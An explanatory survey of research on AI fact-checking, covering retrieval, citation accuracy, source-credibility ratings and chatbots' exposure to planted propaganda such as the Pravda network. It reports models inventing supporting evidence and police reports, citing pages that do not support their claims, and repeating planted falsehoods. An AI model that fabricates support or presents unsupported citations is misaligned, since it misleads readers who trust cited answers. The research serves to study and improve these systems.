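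A larger model helps to some extent. Without search, GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 on AVeriTeC but only 0.63 on X-Fact, where the small models scored higher with search. *ClaimCheck* (2025) found that, without evidence, the small model Qwen3-4B labelled 52 percent of AVeriTeC claims correctly and GPT-4o labelled 53 percent. A system built on Qwen3-4B reached 76 percent with live web search.

These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones encode more facts. But AVeriTeC and X-Fact are older than the models Vazhentsev and colleagues tested, so the results don't show how detectors handle news. In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 19 models judge about 20,000 Chinese claims from memory, roughly half of them false. Average accuracy was 77 percent for claims from before a model's training cutoff and 70 percent for later ones. General knowledge evidently helps with some new claims, such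 as a rumour about a miracle cure, but it would help much less with whether a particular bridge closed this week.

### The Alder Bridge claims

The opening date is the best case for a detector. If the training text covered the bridge well, INTRA might give a wrong year a low score. On claims like those in AVeriTeC, though, its best AUROC is 0.67, so it would rank a false claim as more suspicious than a true one only about two times in three.

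The model's internal activity can reflect only how plausible the sentence about Tuesday's bridge closure is. Bridges do close after inspectors find cracks, so an invented closure would look much like a real one. The claim that accidents have doubled has the same problem unless the training text included the council's figures from both before and after the cut.

INTRA would still score all three claims. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested probes on statements that were neither true nor false. Probes built to choose between "true" and "false" often picked one with high confidence, while probes with a third category did much better. A news checker would need a similar category for claims that its model has no basis for judging.

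### Deciding when to search or ask a person

INTRA needed about 0.06 seconds per claim, compared with 0.95 seconds for asking with search. A signal too weak to give verdicts might still be good enough for choosing which claims to look up. Skipping some searches can also improve accuracy, because irrelevant or conflicting results add uncertainty (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026). In *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026), a system that searched only when its confidence was low retrieved 20 percent fewer passages than one that always searched, and had the best overall F1. However, that test used questions rather than claims from the web.

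*FIRE* (2024) describes a claim checker that uses the model's stated confidence to choose between answering and searching again. Forcing it to search at least once or twice raised costs without improving the results. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) replaces stated confidence with two other signals. *Certainty* is usually the gap between the probabilities of "True" and "False" when the model gives its verdict. To measure *consistency*, the model explains the claim once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and a second model measures how much the explanations contradict each other. For example, a model whose training text clearly gave the year as 1932 should mention 1932 in both explanations.

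If both signals are high, the checker answers from memory. Otherwise it searches, most thoroughly when both are low. With GPT-4o, the new method raised the F1 for false claims from FIRE's 0.58 to 0.62 on scientific claims, and from 0.66 to 0.76 on claims that combine several facts. It also did better in all but a few of the comparisons on other models.

This design is risky for news because an outdated answer never triggers a search if the model gives it confidently and consistently. When Guo, Yang and colleagues gave each model 200 time-sensitive claims, 75 percent of the explanations conflicted with the facts, mainly because the models used outdated information as if it were current. It would be safer to run a search for every claim about events after the training cutoff, whatever the confidence score.

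It may be better to search the web when a model is unsure whether a document supports a claim than when it is unsure whether the claim is true. The system in *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod and Erk, 2026) starts with a document that the user already has open, splits the claim into small facts and uses a compact model to estimate the probability that the document supports each one. Facts that score 0.80 or more count as supported, and those that score 0.25 or less count as refuted. The system runs a search only for the facts in between, using only sources such as PubMed and the World Health Organization. If the results conflict with the document, it answers "not enough information". On 300 biomedical claims, adding the search raised F1 from 0.62 to 0.67. Vinod and Erk do not report results for searching on every fact, so searching selectively may have lowered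 accuracy somewhat.

After a system searches the web, its confidence is a worse guide to whether a person should take over. *Look It Up* (2025) tested four commercial models whose stated confidence matched their accuracy fairly well without web search. Search made all four more accurate, but their confidence then matched their accuracy less well.

An alternative is to let the model answer "uncertain". Yang (2026) tested this on 95 claims with GPT-5.4 in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*. The system answered "uncertain" on six claims and got 87 of the other 89 right. A plain search system with the same model answered all 95 and also made only two mistakes, so allowing "uncertain" brought no visible benefit. The claims were too easy to be a good test, because GPT-5.4 got 92 of them right with no tools at all.

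Abstentions can also have causes other than weak evidence. In the system studied in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026), the model that judged the evidence abstained on some claims, and a rule cancelled any verdict it could not trace to a passage. Given the relevant passage, models with 27 billion and 122 billion parameters abstained on more claims with a definite answer than a model with 9 billion did. An editor who receives only the claims the system abstained on would therefore get some that it had already judged, and would never see its confident mistakes.

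### Checking the checker's explanation

An automated checker usually explains its verdict. The fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) asked for explanations that trace the model's reasoning, refer to specific evidence and point out gaps. But a language model can invent these details. One model in the *CANDY* study accepted a story about a butcher who had killed 12 people in Jilin Province, and cited a police report and confirmation from the local government, although no such case had occurred.

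Guo, Yang and colleagues collected 22,000 explanations from 11 models and compared them by hand with the evidence. They found 4,891 flawed explanations. The most common fault was invented support, in 1,703 cases. The verdict was correct in 428 of the flawed cases, so a correct verdict does not guarantee a sound explanation. When claims that had previously caused errors were rephrased as questions, the rate of invented support in GPT-4o's explanations fell to 14 percent.

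Hallucination detection is much better suited to checking these explanations than the original article. The developer has the prompt, so comparing repeated explanations works again. A police report that appears in only one explanation out of five would be suspicious. If the model is open, the developer can also read its hidden states. Guo, Yang and colleagues did not try any detectors on their flawed explanations, so the best evidence comes from other AI-written text. The strongest probe from Obeso and colleagues caught most of the invented names, dates and citations in long answers, with some false alarms. It might miss a vague reference to "the police report", because it was trained on specific details. Explanations that draw on search results could be even harder to check, since two tests of the same simple probe on answers from retrieved documents gave conflicting results.

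## Does looking up evidence make an AI's verdicts right?

Looking up evidence usually makes verdicts more accurate, as it did for the human-written claims in AVeriTeC and X-Fact. How much a search helps depends mainly on whether it finds the right page. Even a correct verdict can come with a source that doesn't support it.

The usual procedure developed partly from attempts to grade AI-written text. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had chatbots write short biographies, then split them into *atomic facts*, short statements with one piece of information each. A biography's score is the share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports. When people checked the facts, ChatGPT's biographies averaged 58 percent.

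Min and colleagues then tried to automate the checking. Without sources, ChatGPT accepted as true 90 percent of the facts in biographies it had written. When given Wikipedia passages, it accepted 65 percent, which is much closer to the human count. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE also splits a text into single facts but checks them with Google Search, which covers more subjects and more recent events than a fixed source. Both tools were meant for AI output, and Min and colleagues warn that theirs may not suit human writing that deceives by implication.

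### From a claim to a verdict

Suppose a checker has to judge the sentence "Accidents on it have doubled since the council cut its repair budget." It would take roughly these steps:

1. Rewrite the claim so that it makes sense alone, by naming the bridge and, if there are two Alder Bridges, the town.
2. Write search queries, such as "Alder Bridge accidents by year" and "council bridge repair budget".
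3. Search the web or a fixed collection of documents.
4. Rank the results by how well they match the claim, and keep the best few.
5. Give the model the claim and those passages, and ask for a verdict with citations.

Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval*, built a system that first checks a claim against DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. If that does not settle the claim, GPT-4o mini writes three to five search queries, Google returns up to 100 snippets, and the system keeps the best five. On 1,000 FEVER claims that were either supported or refuted, GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 0.80 without retrieval and 0.91 with web search alone. The full system, using a slightly newer model, reached 0.93.

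Ranking often relies on the lists of numbers, or vectors, that represent the meaning of a text. The standard measure of how well two vectors match is their *cosine similarity*:

cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖).

Here **q** is the vector for the claim and **d** is the vector for a passage. The top line multiplies each number in **q** by the number in the same position in **d** and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the claim's vector is (3, 4), a passage at (4, 3) scores 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96 and ranks above a passage at (5, 0), which scores 15 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.60.

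A high score means a passage is about the same thing as the claim, not that it supports it. "The Alder Bridge stayed open on Tuesday" would probably score well against the claim that the bridge closed on Tuesday. This is useful because a checker also needs contradicting evidence. But a report on a different closure, perhaps one from two years ago, could score just as well.

### Where the search goes wrong

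Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, give the best count of what goes wrong. For two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots with web search about each day's BBC news in six languages. The 2,100 questions were multiple-choice, and the chatbots answered 88 percent correctly. Three AI models then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. The Alder Bridge examples in the table are invented.

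| Cause | Share of errors | Alder Bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| The search found little or nothing relevant | 38.8 percent | The council has not published accident figures |
| The source covered the same topic but gave different details | 32.7 percent | The figures cover every bridge in the county |
| The answer was in the wrong format | 9.2 percent | The reply contains no readable verdict |
| The model overrode the evidence with its own beliefs or reasoning | 8.2 percent | A notice gives the closure, but the model answers that the bridge is open |
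| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5 percent | The accidents happened on another bridge in the same report |
| The model misread the right source | 3.3 percent | "Fell by half" becomes "doubled" |
| The model confused dates or used outdated information | 1.8 percent | The notice is about last year's closure |
| The model dropped a qualifier | 1.5 percent | A proposed budget cut becomes an actual one |

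The first two causes account for more than 70 percent of the errors, so finding the right source was a much bigger problem than reading it. The smaller categories are rough, because all three AI models agreed on only 55 percent of the errors.

The second cause is the hardest to notice. A BBC article in Hindi reported that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors. English pages gave 10 to 12 percent, and models based their answers on those pages. Both figures may be right for different years or definitions. A checker that found only the English pages could label an accurate report of the 7 percent figure as refuted and cite a respectable source.

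When a search finds nothing, the right verdict is usually "not enough information", and automated checkers are bad at giving it. Kolli and colleagues' system was right about 93 percent of the FEVER claims with a definite answer, but only 70 percent when the test included undecidable claims. FEVER's labels explain part of the drop. Two human annotators reviewed 150 claims that were labelled undecidable but for which the system had found evidence, and in over 70 percent of cases at least one annotator considered that evidence sufficient.

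A false claim can also distort the search for evidence. When Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail to their questions, the models' accuracy fell from 88–96 percent to 19–70 percent. The most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time. A checker that searched for "why Alder Bridge accidents doubled" would make the same kind of mistake, because the query assumes the claim it is meant to test.

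### The PolitiFact test

PolitiFact rates claims on six levels, from "True" down to "Pants on Fire", which means false and ridiculous. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models could predict PolitiFact's ratings for 6,137 claims from 2007 to 2024. The models were given each claim and who had made it, and could answer with one of the six ratings or "not enough information".

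Some models answered from memory, including *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length first. Four used their developer's web search. In the last condition, DeVerna and colleagues searched a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact's own articles and gave the model the six closest matches. The table shows macro-F1 over the six ratings. The total of 15 models counts the search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini separately.

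| Model | From memory | With web search | With six PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | – | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | – | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.25 | – | 0.80 |
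| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.15 | – | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 |

Every model did badly from memory, and the two smallest did no better than random guessing, which would score about 0.16. Reasoning helped a little at best, with the largest gain being 0.12 for o1 compared with GPT-4o. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly worse with reasoning.

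DeVerna and colleagues call the gains from web search moderate, but search nearly tripled GPT-4o's score and slightly lowered Gemini's. PolitiFact's articles were already online, so a perfect search would have found nearly every rating. Yet GPT-4o's search version linked to the matching article for only 46 percent of claims, and the mini version for 44 percent. The Gemini models gave almost no links, which makes it hard to tell whether they used any search results. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that the systems differ in how they write queries, rank sources and use what they find.

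A model that missed PolitiFact's article would have had to choose one of the six ratings itself, and the line between "Half True" and "Mostly False" is partly a matter of judgement. Some mistakes also matter little to a reader. For example, even with PolitiFact's summaries, GPT-4o's search version identified only 64 percent of the "Pants on Fire" claims, apparently because it rated most of the remaining ones "False".

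A model could score very well in the last column just by copying PolitiFact's verdict, because each summary ended with it and the right summary was among the six for 98 percent of claims. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited by their access to the right information and not by how they reason about it. Their results support the claim about access better than the claim about reasoning, because the test doesn't show how well a model would weigh evidence that comes without a verdict.

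The curated condition is therefore good evidence that AI can match a repeated claim to an existing fact-check, which is useful because politicians and social media users often repeat claims. The condition is weak evidence about how AI would do on the Alder Bridge item, which no fact-checker has covered. The models were also poor at detecting when the right summary was missing, and often gave a rating anyway.

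### Newer models

All 15 models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the six-level test on newer ones. The closest comparison is *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), which had GPT-5.4 score PolitiFact claims by how misleading they were, then used a cut-off to divide them into two groups. The model correctly classified 91 percent of the false or mostly false claims but only 66 percent of the true or mostly true ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.73. Sorting claims into two groups is easier than choosing among six ratings, so this result can't be compared with the scores in the table.

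*Althea* (2026) compared consumer tools on ten claims with known verdicts. ChatGPT (running GPT-5) got all ten right, Google's AI Mode got nine, and Perplexity got eight. Ten claims are far too few to rank the tools.

The BBC test suggests that Google's search problem was temporary. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 95.6 percent, and GPT-5 scored 85.0 percent. Accuracy fell to between 51 and 61 percent in the models that Suzgun and colleagues tested without search. The BBC test scores are probably higher than an ordinary user would see. BBC stories are easier to find than most local news. Accuracy was also 16 to 17 points lower than with multiple choice in a one-day trial where the chatbots had to write their own answers.

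### A fixed collection of medical papers

A checker can avoid some of the web's problems by searching only documents that its developers trust. For *Use of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for COVID-19 Fact-Checking*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected the abstracts of 126,984 peer-reviewed papers on COVID-19. They tested GPT-4 on 500 claims from social media and news outlets. Half of the claims were false, such as "Chewing raw onions can prevent COVID-19."

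GPT-4 alone judged 85.6 percent of the claims correctly. Giving it the closest passages from the abstracts raised this to 94.6 percent and cut errors from 72 to 27. Two other versions had GPT-4 grade the passages before using them. If the passages were irrelevant, one version searched the web instead, and the other rewrote the claim and searched the abstracts again. They reached 97.2 and 97.3 percent, with about half as many errors as simple retrieval.

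This is probably close to the best case for retrieval, because researchers had studied the subject intensively, the abstracts state their findings plainly, and many of the rumours were years old by the time of the test. GPT-4 scored 96.0 percent without retrieval on a second set of 500 claims, which it had written from the papers, so retrieval could improve that score only slightly.

Even here, a trusted collection did not guarantee a relevant answer. In one of the paper's examples, a retrieval system was given the false claim that scientists had confirmed direct transmission from pangolins to humans. It replied that the claim was true, then explained that experts expected another wave of infections. It cited two papers whose titles had nothing to do with pangolins, one on second waves in Europe and the other on health care in India.

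### How much evidence, and where to put it

Giving the model every page that could be relevant can make its verdicts worse. Bernardelle and colleagues took claims with known evidence and hid the evidence in an unrelated Wikipedia article about llamas. They varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and moved the evidence to 11 positions between the beginning and the end.

Accuracy generally fell as the text got longer, and was usually highest when the evidence was at the very beginning or end. On FEVEROUS, giving Llama-3.1-70B only the evidence raised its accuracy from 62 to 82 percent. When the evidence was about 70 percent of the way through 8,000 tokens, accuracy was 64 percent, nearly the same as with no evidence.

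Smaller models could do worse with evidence inside a longer text than with no evidence. Qwen3-8B got 79 percent of a set of climate claims right from memory and 83 percent with the evidence alone. When the evidence came four-fifths of the way through the llama text, it got 47 percent at best. Qwen3-32B was much steadier, and on FEVEROUS it stayed above its memory-only score wherever the evidence appeared.

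These were all fairly small open models, and the best current models may handle long texts better. Unlike an article about llamas, real search results are mostly on the right subject and may contradict one another. Still, it seems sensible to keep only a few passages and put the strongest first. DeVerna and colleagues found that three summaries worked about as well as nine, mostly because the right one was nearly always near the top of the list.

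### Does the verdict rest on the evidence?

A model can read the evidence, ignore it and still give the right verdict from memory. If a verdict does depend on the sentences that the model cites, removing them should change it. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested this in rounds:

1. The model reads a claim and a document, gives a verdict and lists the sentences it used.
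2. The researchers delete those sentences and ask for a new verdict.
3. They repeat the second step until they have removed evidence four times.

An ideal checker would switch to "not enough information" as soon as the evidence was gone, so its accuracy against the original label would drop to zero. Deng and colleagues measure the share of accuracy lost after round *r* as 1 − *a*ᵣ/*a*₀, where *a*₀ is the accuracy with all the evidence and *a*ᵣ the accuracy after *r* removals. A high figure is good. The results for FEVER were:

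| Model | Accuracy with all evidence | Lost after one removal | Lost after four removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87 percent | 55 percent | 78 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81 percent | 75 percent | 98 percent |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83 percent | 67 percent | 95 percent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83 percent | 44 percent | 68 percent |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96 percent | 11 percent | 11 percent |
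| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with REAL | 96 percent | 99 percent | 100 percent |

After one removal, GPT-4o mini still gave the original verdict on about 39% of claims. Some of those verdicts may have been legitimate, because a document can contain a second sentence that supports the claim. That explanation is much less convincing after four removals, when GPT-4o mini still gave the original verdict on about 19%. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes cited an unrelated sentence to justify a verdict it had already given, or cited nothing.

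Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a task, made the problem worse. Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate but almost stopped reacting to missing evidence, because the training examples always contained the evidence and the model never had to learn what to do without it. Deng and colleagues' method, REAL, trains the model on each claim twice, once with the evidence and the correct verdict, and once without the evidence, labelled "not enough information". The model trained this way almost always changed its verdict when the evidence was removed.

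REAL made the model less accurate on some unfamiliar material. On climate claims, the model was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who cares only about accuracy on well-known facts might prefer the ordinary version, since what the model learned in training is often correct. For news, the REAL version looks safer. If a model's training data described the Alder Bridge as open, the model should not repeat that after retrieving a closure notice, and if it can't find a notice, it should report that it can't tell whether the bridge is open.

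### What a citation proves

A link beside a verdict can lead to a relevant page that doesn't support it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were relevant. But the share of citations that supported the facts ranged from only 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

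More searching made the models' citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 two uses of its search tools, the sources supported 79 percent of the cited facts, but with 150 uses they supported only 17 percent. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 80 to 58 percent. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the problem.

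The true rates may be somewhat better. An AI evaluator made the judgements, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of them by hand. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which the model may not have meant it to cover. But in 2023, Min and colleagues also found citations unreliable. Perplexity gave citations for 36 percent of its supported sentences and 38 percent of its unsupported ones, so a citation was no sign that a sentence was right. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) notes earlier findings that people trust an answer more when it has more citations, whether or not the sources support it.

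Several of the failures above can produce a working link to a relevant page that doesn't support the claim. The model may have answered from memory and added a source afterwards, or combined details from two pages and cited only one. For example, a checker might cite the council's closure notice for the claim that inspectors found cracks in the Alder Bridge, when the notice mentions only "maintenance". A reader can catch this only by opening the notice and checking whether it mentions cracks. Even if the notice did mention them, the supported claim would be only as reliable as the notice.

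## How does an automated checker decide which sources to trust?

A search for news of the Alder Bridge might return a council notice, a local newspaper report and a post on an unfamiliar site. Many automated checkers treat the top search results as trustworthy, so the search engine's ranking determines which sources they trust. Developers who want more control can use a fixed list of sources, human ratings of news outlets, ratings by a language model, or agreement between independent pages.

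A fixed list of trusted sources, like the one in Vinod and Erk's biomedical checker, is the simplest option. It works when a few publishers cover the whole subject, but a short list of national newspapers would probably miss the closure of a small bridge.

Ratings by people cover many more sites. NewsGuard, an American company, and the website Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rate thousands of news outlets on criteria such as accuracy, transparency and editorial standards. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes a list of 11,520 sites that merges six sets of ratings, which largely agreed. That list still leaves out most of the web. It may omit the local newspaper and the council's website, even though the council's notice is the best evidence that the bridge closed.

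A language model can rate a site in seconds, even if no person has reviewed it. A checker can also count how many independent pages agree, which requires no ratings, but it has to determine which pages are independent.

### Ten copies of one report

Suppose that before the search, the bridge seems as likely to be closed as open, so the odds that it has closed are 1 to 1. Suppose also that a reporter is four times as likely to write that the bridge has closed when it has as when it hasn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 4. One report gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent. Ten reporters who had each gone to look would give odds of 4¹⁰ to 1, which is more than a million to one.

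Now suppose that one reporter went to look and nine other sites copied the story without checking it. Those nine would have published it whether or not it was true, so each copy multiplies the odds by only 1:

odds = 4 × 1⁹ = 4.

The nine copies leave the probability at 80 percent. A second reporter who visited the bridge would raise it to 94 percent, or odds of 16 to 1.

Copying can make a weak story look well supported, although much of it is harmless, as when newspapers print the same news agency report. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that produce no original reporting and republish material from Russian state media and influencers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* quotes a description of these sites as "seemingly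 independent". A checker that counted websites could treat each one as an independent source.

Sometimes a claim has no witness. NewsGuard reported that the people who first claimed Haitians were eating pets in Ohio admitted they had no first-hand knowledge of it.

A sensible checker would group pages that share wording, an owner or a named origin, and count each group as one source. Rewritten and translated copies are harder to detect. If the checker can't trace two pages to different origins, it is safer to count them as one.

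### How well do models rate news outlets?

For a later version of their paper, Yang and Menczer used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate 7,523 news sites. They gave the models only each site's web address and instructed them to return a credibility score from 0 to 1, or −1 if they had no information about the site.

Yang and Menczer compared the scores by *rank correlation*, which is 1 if two raters put the sites in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' average correlation with the merged expert ratings was 0.50. Their average correlation with one another was 0.79, probably because they were trained on much of the same text. A second model's rating of a site therefore adds less evidence than an independent rating would.

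Larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites, while smaller ones tended to make mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* found the same difference between larger and smaller models when they rated Bangladesh's 20 most popular outlets.

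*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025; later published in *PNAS* as *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*) gave six models the text of 2,286 homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones, and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected 35 percent of those. A checker that used that model would rarely rely on a bad outlet, but it would exclude many good ones.

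*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) found much closer agreement between three open models and MBFC's ratings, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for 27 American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for 20 German ones. These outlets were prominent enough to appear in public surveys, which probably made them easier to rate. Two of the models occasionally named MBFC or other rating organisations in their explanations, so the models may also have been repeating published ratings. That would do no harm for outlets that people have already rated, but it would make the high correlations weak evidence that the models can rate other outlets, which is where a checker would most need them.

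### What cues do the models use?

An outlet's reputation seems to matter more than the content of its pages. When Loru and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini only the web address, its F1 score was 0.77, compared with 0.79 when it could read the homepage. Gemini 1.5 Flash gained more from reading the homepage, improving from 0.78 to 0.86. Yang and Menczer suspect that models summarise descriptions of an outlet from their training text. Such a rating could be out of date if the outlet has changed hands, and a new site would have no reputation to summarise.

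Loru and colleagues also asked the models for keywords that explained their ratings. Typical keywords for reliable outlets were "local news", "scientific" and "data-driven". Those for unreliable outlets included "deep state" and "fake news", but also "trump", "biden" and "vaccines", which serious newspapers also print. These keywords are the models' explanations, so they may not show what produced the ratings. If they do, an outlet could get a lower rating just for covering controversial subjects.

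One possible remedy is to ask the model about specific criteria. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* turns the criteria that professional fact-checkers use into separate prompts and combines the answers. Loru and colleagues tried something similar with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which visited 31 Italian news sites and scored each on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and openness about ownership. Even with these criteria, it identified all the unreliable sites but still tended to rate reliable ones too low.

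### Do the ratings favour one political side?

The models in Loru and colleagues' study wrongly rejected outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable more often when the outlets were right-leaning than when they were centrist or left-leaning. Yang and Menczer found a similar skew when they compared nine models' scores with experts' scores for 2,683 sites with a known political leaning in the United States. Seven of the models rated left-leaning sites significantly higher relative to the experts' scores. Telling a model to answer as a Republican reversed the skew, while telling it to answer as an Independent reduced it and brought the ratings slightly closer to the experts'.

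Wenzel Neves and colleagues also compared the models with the public. The table shows rank correlations for the credibility of the 27 American outlets.

| Group | Agreement with the three models | Agreement with MBFC's experts |
|---|---|---|
| MBFC's experts | 0.80 to 0.84 | – |
| Democrats | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Independents | −0.05 to 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Republicans | −0.24 to −0.01 | −0.47 |

The models' and experts' ratings were both closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may look left-leaning because they agree with experts. This can explain at most part of the skew, because Yang and Menczer still found one after subtracting the experts' scores. The low agreement between the models and the public may also be partly due to the question asked. The models rated factual reporting for the comparison with experts, while the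 public survey was about trustworthiness.

### Countries and languages with little reliable coverage

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well retrieval works outside the United States. The researchers collected 440 false claims and 400 true ones from fact-checking sources in eight regions, including Nepal, Nigeria, Cameroon and the Arab countries, and translated each into eight languages. For every claim, a model wrote a search query and the software fetched five documents, excluding sites on a fixed list of unreliable sources. A model then decided whether the documents supported the claim.

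Accuracy was highest for claims about the United States. For most regions, searching in the local language worked best, and accuracy fell when the language didn't match the region, as with Turkish searches about Cameroon. Searches in Igbo, a Nigerian language with little presence on the web, gave poor results throughout.

The system also rejected many true claims. It was meant to stop a model from writing articles about false claims, and it reduced such articles by up to 53 percent, but the model also wrote considerably fewer articles about true claims. Khan and colleagues think the system probably treated a lack of confirmation as a sign that a claim was false. It could only label claims "factual" or "non-factual", so a third verdict for missing evidence might have prevented some of these errors. Without one, true reports from places with little coverage are the most likely to be rejected.

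Government influence over the media can also make sources in a language less reliable. For NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages. In Russian and Chinese, more than half of the responses contained a false claim or gave no answer. Both languages have plenty of text online, so government influence is a more likely cause than thin coverage. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which models were more positive about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese than in English. The study found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. For claims about such countries, a checker should also search in at least one language other than the country's own.

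### Pages planted for AI systems to find

Some publishers may be trying to influence AI systems. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, argue that the Pravda network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024, is aimed at chatbots more than at human readers. For NewsGuard, they tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, and the chatbots repeated the stories 33 percent of the time. The news site The Decoder reports that 48 percent of the answers debunked the story and 18 percent were inconclusive. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles, according to Daly in the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media.

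*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, disputes this account. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for not separating false claims that chatbots repeated from ones they flagged as disinformation.

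In their own test, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times each from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to back a false claim. Fourteen of the 34 citations came in response to NewsGuard's own prompts, and the other 20 came from prompts about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. The researchers conclude that the main cause is *data voids*, topics that reputable sources hardly cover, so that a search finds little except bad pages.

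The figures of 33 and 5 percent are not directly comparable, because the prompts, chatbots and scoring rules all differed. With only 13 prompts, the smaller figure could also change a lot if different claims were chosen. But the pattern of citations is good evidence that gaps in coverage matter. Planting could still be harmful, because a gap explains why a chatbot used a bad page but not why the page was there. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) notes earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting these gaps.

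Thirty answers cited Pravda without supporting it, and only one of them identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented Pravda's claims as one side of "conflicting reports". An automated checker that did the same might label a false claim "not enough evidence" instead of "refuted".

More recent audits cover false news claims from any source, not just Pravda. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that leading chatbots repeated such claims 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent a year later. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that between the two audits, developers had given chatbots web access and made them refuse fewer questions. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate at just over 28 percent by January 2026.

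In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They also failed less often than ordinary search results. A search counted as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories. Reliability therefore depends a good deal on how a product uses its search results.

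### Which defences help?

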